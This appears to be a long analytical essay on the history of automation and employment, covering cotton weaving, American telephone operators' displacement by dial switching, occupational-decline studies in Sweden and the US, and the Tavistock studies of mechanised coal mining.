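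The same calculation shows why spinning machines helped weavers. Cheap yarn lowered the price of cloth but did not change the labour needed to weave a yard of it. If the price of cloth fell by a quarter and sales rose by 54 per cent, the industry needed 54 per cent more weaving. Once the power loom reduced the labour needed per yard, growing sales of cloth no longer guaranteed more work for hand weavers.

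Even if the number of jobs rises by 41 per cent, the people who lost the old jobs may get none of the new ones. In cotton, the new work was in factories, often in another town, and went largely to women and children, whom employers could pay less and control more easily than experienced men.

### Why cloth-making stopped adding jobs

The elasticity changes over time. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimates that for cotton cloth in the United States it was about 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. By the sum above, halving the price of cloth and the labour needed per yard would have more than doubled employment in 1810 and cut it by about 49 per cent in 1995.

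Bessen's explanation starts from the many uses for cloth, some worth much more to people than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy it only for the most valuable uses, such as a first set of clothes. As the price falls, a second set becomes worth buying, then curtains, then furniture covers. An early price cut brings in a great many new uses, but a later one adds few because most uses are already affordable. *Automation and jobs* describes the average adult of the early nineteenth century as owning one set of clothing, and most people by the middle of the twentieth as having full closets.

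American output of cotton cloth per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption rose a hundredfold, which suggests that employment should have more than tripled. Productivity continued to rise in the twentieth century, but sales no longer kept up. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Foreign competition caused some of the losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the earlier decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand. He finds that employment in steel and cars rose and fell in the same way.

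Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough", and his figures are for American consumers. British mills also sold abroad, and cotton goods rose from 6 per cent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 per cent in the mid-1810s, so demand for British cloth probably kept growing for longer. Bessen argues more broadly that whether an industry gains or loses jobs depends on how elastic demand is, not on how fast the work is automated. If demand is elastic enough, faster automation creates jobs faster. The effect on programmers' jobs therefore depends largely on how much more software people would want if it cost less.

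As Bessen himself points out, demand affects employment only as long as the work still needs people. If a machine does the entire job, selling ten times as much creates no work for the people who used to do it. Hand spinners were in this position by the 1830s, when the country was using far more yarn than ever.

### Easy entry and low pay

Demand helps explain how many people an industry employs, but not how well it pays them. Factories took on tens of thousands of new workers after 1820 without raising wages much. One reason, according to Autor and Thompson's *Expertise*, is that a machine can change who is able to do a job.

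Inventory clerks lost their hard tasks to computers, and their pay fell as more people entered the occupation. Bookkeepers lost their easy tasks, and their pay rose as their numbers fell. Separately from this effect, an occupation that gains tasks tends to gain both jobs and pay, because its workers have more to do.

Autor and Thompson also estimated these effects across all the occupations in their data. With the number of tasks held constant, a rise in required expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with roughly 2 per cent higher pay and 5 per cent lower employment over a decade, relative to other occupations. They could not tell how much of the change in average pay came from existing workers earning more or less, and how much from different people entering the job. For example, an inventory clerk who stayed from 1980 to 2018 may have kept the same wage while lower-paid newcomers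 pulled down the average.

The model fits power-loom weaving fairly well, since the machine did the skilled part and owners could hire less experienced people. It fits the earlier fall in hand weavers' pay less well, because their tasks had not yet changed and the trade had always been easy to enter. Acemoglu and Johnson sometimes call the weavers skilled artisans, but elsewhere say the trade was easy to learn and needed little established expertise. If the second description is right for most cotton weavers, the wages of the golden age reflected a temporary shortage of weavers, which was bound to attract competition.

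The model also assumes that every job contains some simple tasks that machines can't take over, so it doesn't cover an occupation with nothing left to do. Four occupations in the data, including telephone operators and a group of textile machine operators, lost so many workers that Autor and Thompson reran the employment analysis without them and got much the same result. The handloom weavers of the 1840s belong with these exceptions because they had no simpler part of the job to fall back on.

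### Machines, employers or the price of bread

People have argued since the weavers' own time about who or what was to blame. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. But two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he said that replacing labour with machines was "often very injurious" to workers.

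Ricardo traced his mistake to his assumption that whenever a country's net income rose, its gross income would rise too. Net income here means the profit and rent that go to owners, and gross income is the whole product, including what supports the workers. He now saw that a machine could increase net income while reducing gross income, so an owner might gain from a machine that left less to pay wages with.

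Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief when the weavers' protests were at their height. The evidence is circumstantial, as they more or less admit, and nobody has found the moment when he changed his view. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues read his chapter on machinery as showing that he still expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour in the long run.

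Their explanation is partly economic and partly political. Employers hire based on how much one more worker would add, not how much the average worker produces. A power loom greatly raises average output, but if a shed of looms needs only a few people to mind it, an extra weaver may add very little, so competition for labour won't necessarily push wages up. They argue that wages rise when new technology also creates new tasks for people, or when related industries expand enough to hire them. Spinning machines led to more hiring in a related industry, weaving, but power looms had neither effect, at least until railways and heavy industry later brought new kinds of work.

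The political half of the argument is that workers also need enough power to claim a share. Before 1832 fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote, and the law kept workers from bargaining together, while the factory owners' agreement about hiring went unpunished. This helps explain why factory workers' real pay rose little between about 1820 and 1850, while some owners grew very rich. It is less convincing for the handloom weavers, who had no more votes in the 1790s, when they were earning 40 shillings a week, than in 1820. To protect those wages they would have had to keep other people out of the trade, which would have been difficult with looms in private homes all over Lancashire, even if unions had been legal.

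The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) argues that machines were not to blame. It accepts that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) barely rose between 1790 and 1840, but notes that they had grown no faster in the previous half-century. Steam power spread slowly, and by 1830 all of Britain was using about 160,000 horsepower, roughly what 1,000 modern cars produce. The population was also growing fast, so any growth in purchasing power was an achievement. Wages look better when measured against the prices of what British workers produced rather than what they bought. The Economist concludes that employers paid reasonably fairly, and that the damage came from high food prices caused by war and tariffs on imported grain.

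Food prices can't explain what happened to the handloom weavers in particular, because the fall in their pay from 240 pence to 99 is in money, before any adjustment for prices. Factory workers faced the same price rises, which reduced what their wages could buy by about 10 per cent between 1806 and 1820, but their money wages hardly changed. Weavers also lost nearly 60 per cent of their money wages. Food prices certainly hurt, and Acemoglu and Johnson also mention the effect of the Napoleonic Wars on grain. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers* notes that Ricardo wanted to repeal the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain.

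It is harder to settle how much real wages rose for British workers as a whole, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure the cost of living. Historians broadly agree on money wages, and that real wages were stagnant up to 1815. From 1815 to 1851, Gregory Clark finds that real wages rose by 51 per cent, while Charles Feinstein finds 21 per cent and Robert Allen 25. An early disagreement was over how much families spent on bread. Clark's 2005 index gave bread and flour 18.5 per cent of a working family's budget, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while Feinstein used about 30 per cent. Clark later raised the share, but he kept food-price series that Allen had criticised. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, which suits their argument, but they show that weavers' pay collapsed whichever index one uses.

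The Economist also says that new technology has never spread fast enough to leave large numbers of people unemployed for long. Its evidence is that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and that unemployment generally stayed modest. Schneider's hand spinners are a serious counterexample. Few of these women had a formal occupation or a single employer, so when they lost their spinning work they often went a winter without earnings, which a count of people in work could easily miss.

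## Who bore the loss when telephone switching was automated

American telephone operators are much easier to trace than hand spinners, because most of them worked for one company and the census listed their occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these records to study who lost when dial telephones arrived. Most of the loss fell on women who were already operators, particularly those over 25. Young women who reached working age afterwards seem to have been about as likely to have a job as young women before them, though teenagers more often ended up in badly paid ones.

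### From switchboard to dial

Before dial telephones, an operator connected every call by plugging a cord into a switchboard at a local exchange, which served up to 10,000 subscribers. According to *Telephone Operators*, an article in ETHW, an online encyclopedia of engineering history, calls in large cities came in so fast by about 1910 that operators could hardly take their eyes off the board.

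The first operators were men and boys. A Boston company hired the first woman, Emma Nutt, in 1878, and others soon did the same. According to a history by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, companies hired women because they considered them more polite, patient and reliable than men, and could pay them less. Applicants needed good hearing, a pleasing voice, quick arithmetic and the ability to stay calm with irritable customers, and companies preferred women who lived with their families. AT&T, which ran most of the network, hired no Black operators until after 1940. The job paid better than factory work, but the pace was exhausting, and in some years 40 per cent of operators left.

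Because turnover was so high, closing a switchboard affected many more women than those working at it. To keep 100 positions filled, a company had to hire about 40 women a year, or 400 over a decade. At any one time around 1920, about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were operators, but Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 per cent of white American-born women born around 1900 did the job at some point.

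With a dial telephone, callers made the connection themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses down the line, which moved a series of switches at the exchange to link the two telephones. The changeover to dial, or cutover, took only a few minutes, but a company needed two or three years to prepare for it because it had to get regulators' approval, hand out new telephones and print new directories. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which took more experience than connecting local calls.

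AT&T had about a third of its telephones on dial by 1930 but did not finish converting until 1978, partly because it saw less need for the machines in smaller places. National totals therefore show little of what was happening in the cities that had converted. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, and according to ETHW, the number at AT&T peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. The occupation was closing to beginners well before that peak. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of young, white, American-born women operating switchboards for telephone companies fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators rose from 74,000 to 110,000.

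### Comparing cities and tracing women

Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They concentrated on 2,846 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because the company usually converted everyone in a city of that size at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover by 1940. Larger cities tended to convert earlier, but the timing also depended a good deal on chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939.

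To measure the effect on young women entering the workforce, the study looked at women aged 16 to 25 in each census from 1910 to 1940. It subtracted the change in cities without a cutover from the change over the same years in cities of similar size that had one. Suppose the share of young women in work rises from 40 to 42 per cent in a dial city, and from 40 to 43 per cent in a similar city that still has switchboards. The estimated effect of dial is then a loss of one percentage point, even though employment went up. This method works only if the two cities would otherwise have changed in the same way. Employment in the two groups of cities had followed similar trends before the cutovers, which supports this assumption.

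To study incumbent operators, the researchers had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart, which was difficult because many women changed their surnames when they married. They used FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users build family trees and attach census records to their relatives, and traced about 27,000 operators, or 17 per cent of those they were looking for. They then compared these operators with other working women from the same neighbourhoods of similar age, race and family situation.

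They also weighted the sample to make it more representative. But a woman without descendants is less likely to appear in a family tree, and she may also have been more likely to make a career at the switchboard. The weights account for whether she had married or had children by the first census, but not for what happened to her later.

### The women at the switchboard

A cutover made operators about 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators at the next census. Only about a quarter of operators stayed in the job for ten years where there was no cutover, so this was a drop of roughly a third. The effect was largest for women over 25.

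| Age at first census | Still an operator ten years later, without a cutover | Effect of a cutover on still being an operator | Effect of a cutover on having any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | about 17% | −5 points | −3 to −4 points |
| 21–25 | about 25% | −7 to −8 points | about −3 points |
| Over 25 | about 40% | −12 to −14 points | about −7 points |

Out of 100 operators over 25 in a city that kept its switchboards, about 40 would still be operators ten years later, compared with about 27 in a city that adopted dial. Of the 13 who made up the difference, roughly seven had no job. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for women under 26, since many would have left work by then anyway.

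Women who stayed in work tended to move to worse-paid occupations. The census did not record wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each occupation the median pay of the women who held it that year. By this measure, after a cutover former operators worked in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those they would otherwise have held. The cutover also made them about 10 percentage points more likely to have dropped to a lower pay band. These figures may understate the harm, because they miss pay cuts within an occupation and any unemployment that began and ended between censuses.

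In a survey published in 1933 for the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, Ethel Best followed up 78 operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs to dial service. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in clerical jobs, seven on private switchboards and four in factories. That leaves 27, more than a third, in neither group. Many of the women who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less than before.

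The company asked local businesses to help find work for its operators, but the census suggests that few stayed in the telephone industry for long. A cutover raised an operator's chance of having a different job in the industry ten years later by only about one percentage point. In Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, Feigenbaum writes that AT&T talked about retraining but largely left the women to fend for themselves. In 1925 the *Indianapolis Star* reported, under the headline "Cupid Beats Out Old Man Hunger", that 25 of the city's 250 displaced operators were about to marry. However, the census shows no clear rise in marriage among younger operators after a cutover, and only a weak sign of one among those over 25.

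### The young women who came later

Cutovers to automatic switching reduced the number of young operators by 50 to 80 per cent almost immediately. In a typical city this removed nearly 2 per cent of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held. Yet the share of these women in work hardly changed. Operator jobs fell by 0.66 percentage points as a share of all young women, working or not, while overall employment rose by 0.03 points. The shares who married or stayed in school did not rise noticeably either.

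Short summaries of the research overstate how certain this result is. The margin of error on the employment figure is about 0.8 points either way, so the estimate doesn't quite rule out one fewer young woman in work for every operator job lost. The case for a smooth adjustment is stronger because Feigenbaum and Gross also tracked which other occupations grew. The table gives the change in each occupation's share of working women, in percentage points.

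| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Entrants bore some of the loss, in the form of worse first jobs. For women in their early twenties, office jobs that paid about as well as the switchboard grew slightly more than restaurant jobs. For teenagers, most of the growth was in restaurants, which paid less, and the increase in secretarial jobs was small enough to be chance. The average pay level of teenagers' occupations fell by about 2 per cent, but the older group's barely changed. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, an earlier summary of the same research, puts the dividing line between ages 18 and 19.

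### Where the other jobs came from

In the cotton industry, machines added jobs for a long time because they made cloth cheaper and people bought much more of it. Lower prices can't explain the growth in office and restaurant work here, because AT&T didn't pass its savings on to customers and often used a cutover as grounds for raising its rates. Dialling also saved businesses little time, less than an hour and a half a year for each telephone. The new equipment needed technicians, but the company hired men for those jobs.

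Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women had to accept lower wages to find work, but they had wage data for only one census and could not rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction. Young white women also don't appear to have pushed other people out of office and restaurant jobs, since their share of those jobs did not rise after cutovers.

The study's preferred explanation is that employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretarial workers before, so it counts as new work even though the occupation already existed. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take shorthand notes on patients. Perhaps doctors and lawyers had wanted such staff for years but could not compete with the telephone company for them.

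This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect and comes only from secretarial work. Restaurant jobs grew more than secretarial jobs, yet Feigenbaum and Gross found no similar spread of restaurant work into new industries. Although drugstores were starting to employ food servers in this period, most of the extra jobs may have been ordinary waitressing in restaurants.

In some cities, other work did not make up for the lost jobs. Cities that depended heavily on manufacturing adjusted less well, probably because factories mainly hired men and had less use for young women in offices. Where the start of the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after cutovers, and it fell more in places with deeper slumps. Broadstreet describes a 1956 congressional report on automation whose main recommendation was, in effect, to hope that the economy would grow fast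 enough to absorb displaced workers, a policy that would have done little for young women in those cities in the early 1930s.

Even outside the Depression, the telephone operators were in some ways a favourable case. Only about 2 per cent of young women's jobs disappeared in each city, and office work for women was expanding across the country. The operators were white and often had a high school education, so employers offered them jobs that they refused to others. Many operators left after a few years anyway, so relatively few had long careers to lose. Workers who expect to stay in an occupation for life might suffer much more. On the other hand, cutovers replaced most of a city's local operators overnight, and most workers facing automation today will probably have longer to adjust.

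### Declining occupations in Sweden

Research on whole economies helps show how typical the operators' experience was. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedish workers from 1985, when they were between 25 and 36, until 2013. The study identified occupations in which American employment had fallen by more than a quarter since the mid-1980s and matched them to Swedish job codes. About 13 per cent of Swedish employees worked in these occupations in 1985, among them typists, machine fitters and office telephone operators.

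The researchers compared these workers with others of the same age, sex, education, earnings and county whose occupations did not decline. They also used official American forecasts from the 1980s to allow for declines that people could have foreseen. Over the next 28 years, workers in declining occupations earned about 5 per cent less in total than the comparison group, a loss of roughly 17 months' pay. They earned about 2 per cent less than people in similar occupations and industries. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the working time they lost, and retraining for a little under a tenth.

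Workers who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost more than the average, at 8 to 11 per cent, or two to three years' pay. A simple model of job choice predicts the opposite. If people could change occupations freely, the best typists would lose most when typing declined, because they would give up a high wage with no guarantee of being equally good at, say, working as a cashier. Edin and colleagues could explain their result only by assuming that finding a new job takes time, and takes longer for less able workers.

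These losses are generally smaller than those measured in studies of mass layoffs. An employer can shrink an occupation over decades by not replacing people who retire, which gives the rest time to move to other work. Swedish retraining programmes and unions that generally welcomed new technology may also have helped, although the same researchers found similarly modest, if less certain, losses in the United States. As with the operators, losses were greater in bad times, in this case the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008.

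### New technology and pay in the United States

The Swedish research starts from occupations that shrank, so it can't show what happens when new technology makes an occupation grow. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) covered both situations by comparing the wording of American patents with official job descriptions. It used "breakthrough" patents, which differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. Patents that resembled a job's routine tasks counted as labour-saving, such as an automated payment system for car parks, which resembled the routine work of parking attendants. Patents that resembled non-routine tasks counted as labour-augmenting, meaning that they helped people do the work, such as one for estimating construction costs, which resembled the work of architects.

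The researchers then used Social Security records to follow the earnings of workers aged 25 to 55 between 1981 and 2016. They compared a worker whose job had typical exposure to new patents with one whose job was more exposed than those of 90 percent of workers.

Workers more exposed to labour-saving technology earned 2.2 to 2.9 per cent less over the next five years than less exposed workers. Average pay in the occupation fell by only about 0.4 per cent over the same period, probably because the mix of people in it changed. The average loss among workers was about the same for young and old, well paid and badly paid, and people with and without degrees. But a few people lost far more than most, because about half of the average loss came from a rise of 1.1 percentage points in the chance of losing a job and suffering a large drop in earnings.

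Where technology augmented labour, total pay in the more exposed occupations rose by about 9 per cent over a decade, mainly because employers hired more people. Entrants earned 2.4 to 4.1 per cent more than similar incumbents had earned before, but incumbents' own earnings fell by 1 to 1.7 per cent over five years. Workers under 35 and those who earned less than most of their colleagues lost almost nothing, while the best-paid 5 per cent in an occupation lost 4.6 per cent. Kogan and colleagues think the best-paid workers' skills were partly tied to older methods and lost value when the methods changed.

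This evidence has some weaknesses. The date of a patent doesn't show when employers began to use the invention, or whether they did. The sample of entrants was small, and people who choose to enter a changing occupation may differ from those who don't. The losses are also only part of the effect on pay, because new technology raised earnings across the industries that developed it, including for workers whose tasks it didn't affect.

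The research on telephone operators found that automation harmed older workers more than younger ones, but Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology did no more harm to older workers. Their youngest workers were 25, so they had no group comparable to the teenage operators, most of whom would soon have left the switchboard anyway. American women over 25 in the 1920s probably also had fewer other jobs open to them than workers of that age did in the 1990s.

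The Swedish and American results by pay are compatible. In Sweden, the lowest-paid workers lost most because their occupations were shrinking and they had trouble finding other work. The highly paid Americans who lost worked in occupations that were adding jobs, but employers came to value their particular expertise less. The same could happen to experienced programmers even if coding agents lead companies to hire more programmers.

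## How mechanisation changed the work of the coal miners who stayed

From 1949, researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London studied British pits where machines had taken over the cutting and carrying of coal. One of the first researchers, Ken Bamforth, had been a miner himself. Their studies describe what the work was like after mechanisation, while census and wage records show only who kept a job and what it paid. They found that most men were doing narrower jobs than before, but that a few teams had organised their work with the same machinery quite differently.

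### The hewer's whole job

In the nineteenth century, British miners got almost all their coal by hand. Each hewer worked his own stretch of the seam, alone or with one or two workmates. He cut a slot under the coal with a pick, brought down the coal above it, propped the roof with timber and shovelled the coal into tubs. Tomaney (1991), in *Technical Change and the Transformation of Work*, explains that this work needed little supervision. Employers paid by results, so a hewer who rested earned less. The deputy, the lowest-ranking official underground, checked that men were in the right place and followed the safety rules, but he had no timetable to enforce.

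The American economist Carter Goodrich described a similar independence in the United States in *The miner's freedom* (1925). He also called it "indiscipline", and noted that factory foremen avoided hiring miners when they could because of their attitude to work. He had earlier reported a British case in which a magistrate asked an overman, a more senior official, why he had never seen a certain miner working when his job was to visit every working place twice a day. The overman said the men always stopped when they saw him coming, sat down and waited for him to go.

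Miners also had their own ways of sharing out the work. Some places in a pit were much easier to work than others, and a man's earnings depended on which one he got. In Durham and Northumberland, the local union branch drew lots every three months to decide who worked where, so that managers could not reward their favourites. American miners had a rule called the "square turn", which gave each man an equal share of the empty coal cars.

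Not every miner had this much freedom. In Nottinghamshire and some other coalfields, a subcontractor called a butty took on a stretch of coal and paid other men to work it. Officials sometimes watched the putters, who brought the tubs, more closely than the hewers. Mining by hand was also exhausting. In districts where cutting machines were common, men often preferred the machine-cut faces because the work was easier and paid more, and managers had trouble finding anyone to work the other seams by hand.

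### One job becomes three shifts

The coal-cutter and the conveyor made the new system possible. Even early twentieth-century cutting machines could undercut a seam two or three times as fast as a man with a pick. The conveyor carried coal along the face to the tunnels, called gates, that led towards the shaft. By 1939, conveyors carried 58 per cent of British output along the face, but men still had to shovel the coal on to them.

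Managers first tried a looser arrangement, as Tailby (1990) shows in *Labour Utilization and Labour Management in the British Coalmining Industry, 1900–1940*. Under the "long face" system, a crew took the cutter along several lengths of face in turn, and colliers followed to fill the tubs, often still setting their own props. This wasted a lot of machine time because the crew had to drag the cutter round the roadways between lengths, and any delay in clearing the coal stopped it. Deputies had to keep moving colliers to wherever there was coal to fill.

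By the mid-1920s, most of these mines had gone over to what engineers called the unit system, later known simply as longwall mining. Managers now planned every job in advance around a face of 100 to 120 yards, which one machine could cut in a single shift. The details varied between pits, but the full cycle took 24 hours and went roughly like this:

1. On the cutting shift, a crew ran the machine along the whole face and made a slot several feet deep under the coal. Other men cleared out the slot, drilled holes in the coal and broke it up with explosives.
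2. On the filling shift, fillers shovelled the coal on to the conveyor and put up supports as they exposed new roof.
3. On the third shift, men called pullers moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward. Stonemen extended the gates so that the tunnels kept up with the face, and the cutting crew could then start again.

A hewer had done all of this in his own place and could vary the order and the pace. Most longwall men had one task, and each shift depended on the previous shift finishing its work. Managers now did the planning, much as Braverman described in Taylor's machine shops.

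Managers had an expensive machine to pay for, so they wanted a full cut every day. They also didn't want colliers to ease off because the machine helped them. In 1926 the *Colliery Guardian*, the industry's trade journal, calculated that a filler in a three-foot seam could load six tons a shift under the older method and at least ten with a conveyor. At those rates, a face that produced 60 tons would need six fillers instead of ten. Each of the six would spend his shift shovelling, without the changes of task that had broken up a hewer's day.

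Despite all this planning, the results were disappointing. British machines cut 58.5 million tons of coal in 1927 and 142 million in 1939, but output per man across the industry peaked in 1933 and then declined, partly because of poor underground transport. American engineers had similar doubts about their own mines. Hyslop (1946) warned in *Increasing Mine Production* that machinery could improve quickly while efficiency improved much more slowly.

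### Alone on the face, dependent on strangers

Bamforth and the psychologist Eric Trist argued that much of the trouble came from the way managers had divided the work. Their 1951 article, "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting", became the classic account of what mechanisation did to miners.

Fillers perhaps had the hardest position. In the Northern Mine Research Society's *To describe a ‘piece’ of coal*, a former miner remembers seven men sharing a face of just over eighty yards, each with about twelve yards of coal to clear every shift. They drew numbers from a hat for their places, much as hewers had drawn lots, but each man then kept his stretch for as long as the face lasted.

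A filler worked largely alone but relied on men he rarely met. The Lean Thinker's *What is a “Socio-Technical System?* (2022), following Trist and Bamforth, calls this "isolated dependence". If the cutting crew had left some coal attached to the floor, or the drillers had put their holes in the wrong place, the filler had more to do in the same time, and the people responsible had already gone home.

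Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode about the article, lists the consequences as poor morale, infighting, blame and growing resistance to management. Trist and Bamforth thought that the men's ways of coping often made things worse. Some formed small cliques that excluded others, and some looked after only themselves. Shifts blamed one another for bad work, and since they hardly met, they couldn't easily find out who was at fault. Men also stayed away from work for relief, and absence in the industry averaged about 20 per cent at the time. Trist and Bamforth wrote that the men had come to accept low output as normal.

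The article is convincing on how one shift's shortcuts became the next shift's problem, but it can't show how common each reaction was because it drew mainly on long conversations with about twenty informants. Its account of the older system relied on people's memories, and miners may well have forgotten some of the quarrels in hand-got pits.

The article also left out what had prompted the research. Bamforth had gone back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work and found men running a new seam, the Haighmoor, in small groups that swapped jobs and shifts among themselves. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) reports that output there was high and that absences and accidents were few. A manager had devised the technical layout, but the men had proposed how to staff it, based on how small groups had worked before mechanisation. The regional board of the nationalised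 coal industry stopped the research and objected to any mention of the new system in the article. It maintained that such groups might manage the short faces in the Haighmoor but could never run a longwall.

### Two faces in Durham

Some miners in north-west Durham were already proving the board wrong by running ordinary longwall faces with composite working, in which team members share all the tasks, all the shifts and one pay note. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared one of these teams with a conventional team at a neighbouring pit. Both teams worked the same seam with the same kind of cutting machine, and each had a pair of 80-yard faces on either side of a main tunnel.

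| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks each man did, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Time on work that did not advance the cycle | 32% | 0.5% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Absence, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |

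Conventional miners spent a third of their time on other work, which helps explain the rest of the table. Only 7 percentage points of this were unavoidable, and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another. The cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they didn't worry about leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers concentrated on tonnage and gave little thought to how the pullers would get past their roof supports. The pullers left old supports in the path of the cutting machine. Nobody objected very strongly, because the pit paid for the extra work from a price list that ran to 170 items in a single quarter.

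On the composite face, careless work cost the whole team money. The men earned a fixed minimum, which covered minor jobs and any extra work, plus an output bonus that made up 42 per cent of their potential pay. A group that finished early went straight on to the next task, which a conventional group could not do because that task belonged to someone else. The composite team went 65 weeks without missing a cut, while the conventional team went only 12 and usually needed extra men to keep up.

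Differences between the two sites explain part of the composite team's advantage. The composite team had 26 inches of coal to work, against 21 inches for the conventional team, although it also had a thicker layer of stone. The conventional team had more delays from the haulage that took its coal away. Trist and colleagues estimated that a perfectly efficient team could have produced 5.6 tons per man at the composite site and 4.5 at the conventional one. The composite team reached 95 per cent of its potential and the conventional team 78 per cent. On these figures, composite working accounts for an advantage of about 22 per cent, compared with a 51 per cent difference in raw tonnage.

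The researchers also calculated a figure of 67 per cent for the conventional team without allowing for the poor haulage. They had some reason to make no allowance, because managers kept taking men off haulage repairs to help at faces that had fallen behind. But the seam had also outgrown the haulage system, which was hardly the team's fault. In his 1981 account, Trist puts the gain in output at 25 per cent, close to the cautious estimate, but he wrongly describes the two faces as "similar in every respect" apart from the organisation of work.

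There are other reasons for caution. The study compared one face of each kind, and nobody assigned the men at random. The composite team had chosen its own members, so it may have attracted better or keener miners. Managers explained away the conventional results by pointing out that several faces in that seam were near the end of their lives and had received little investment. The Tavistock researchers had believed in self-governing groups since the Haighmoor, and the estimates of what each face could have produced relied partly on judgement. Trist and colleagues accepted that some conventional faces would outperform some composite ones, but claimed to have established "the direction, if not the magnitude" of the effect, which seems about right.

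### Rotation or shared pay?

The two Durham teams differed in pay, in their freedom to move on to the next task and in how many jobs each man did, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A second comparison helps, between the same composite team and another in the next part of the seam. Each team had 41 men, who shared one pay note and carried on with whatever task came next. But the men in the second team tended to stick to one main job and one place, while those in the first rotated.

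Both teams produced about 5.3 tons per man, and together they lost only 12.5 of the 730 cycles managers scheduled over 20 months. The rotating team extracted slightly more of the coal available to it, but only by 20 or 30 tons a week. Most of the gain in output therefore seems to have come from what the teams had in common, probably the shared pay and the freedom to carry on, rather than from rotating jobs.

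Rotation had a clearer effect on how the men coped when conditions got worse. Towards the end, the coal became thinner and the stone thicker, and the teams had to work faster. Single-day absences doubled in the team whose men kept to one job but hardly changed in the team that rotated. Trist and colleagues explain this partly by how each team dealt with delays. Men with fixed jobs felt they had to make up all the lost time before the end of their own shift. Men who rotated knew what the next shift's work was like and were willing to let that shift make up some of the time.

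This is a much closer match than the first comparison, since the two teams had the same pit, seam, equipment and pay agreement, but it still covers only two teams. Composite working let the men decide who did the worst jobs, but it gave them no control over some of the things that mattered most, including how heavy the work was and what the pit paid for. In the last phase, each filler had to handle 17.5 tons of coal and stone a shift. The bonus depended only on the volume of coal, so the team earned nothing extra for shifting more stone.

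### Why so few pits adopted it

Composite working cost little to introduce, but it changed what supervisors did. Deputies on the conventional face had spent most of their time arguing about pay and dealing with emergencies, so on the composite face they had to find something else to do. Some felt that their jobs had vanished. The pit also turned out to need only two of its three overmen. The manager was pleased and said, "Now, I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." Getting that far had taken a year of negotiations, which Trist and colleagues thought could easily have failed without support from higher up.

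Senior managers elsewhere were less willing to give up control. Trist recalled that the board in South Yorkshire feared giving power to self-governing groups just when it wanted tighter control to speed up mechanisation. In the East Midlands, groups of 20 to 25 men, all paid the same daily wage, ran a new system of continuous mining, which had begun to spread to six pits. Then a new chairman took over and stopped the research. He judged the project only by its cutting machine, which he thought less promising than a rival machine.

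The unions did little to help either. In the East Midlands, the regional union negotiated special pay for men who operated the new equipment, which divided teams whose members had all earned the same. Bonuses for other classes of worker divided them further, and the conventional system returned within a year or two. In Durham, the regional union supported the research and sent the results to its national executive, but the researchers never received a reply.

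The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham findings when it received them in 1958. By then the industry was losing customers to oil, and the Board's priorities were closing uneconomic pits and getting the union to agree to a new national pay system for mechanised faces. It didn't want to jeopardise either plan. Another Tavistock researcher, Hugh Murray, later found that quite a few pits had signed composite agreements in the mid-1950s, but people had treated them as ordinary wage settlements, so managers at other pits had little reason to think there was a new way of working to copy.

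Trist took part in most of these events, so his account favours the experiments. He also suggested that opponents acted from unconscious envy of the people who had thought of the idea. The ordinary reasons seem enough to explain the opposition, since a regional board that expects to lose power has a motive to resist whether or not it envies anyone.

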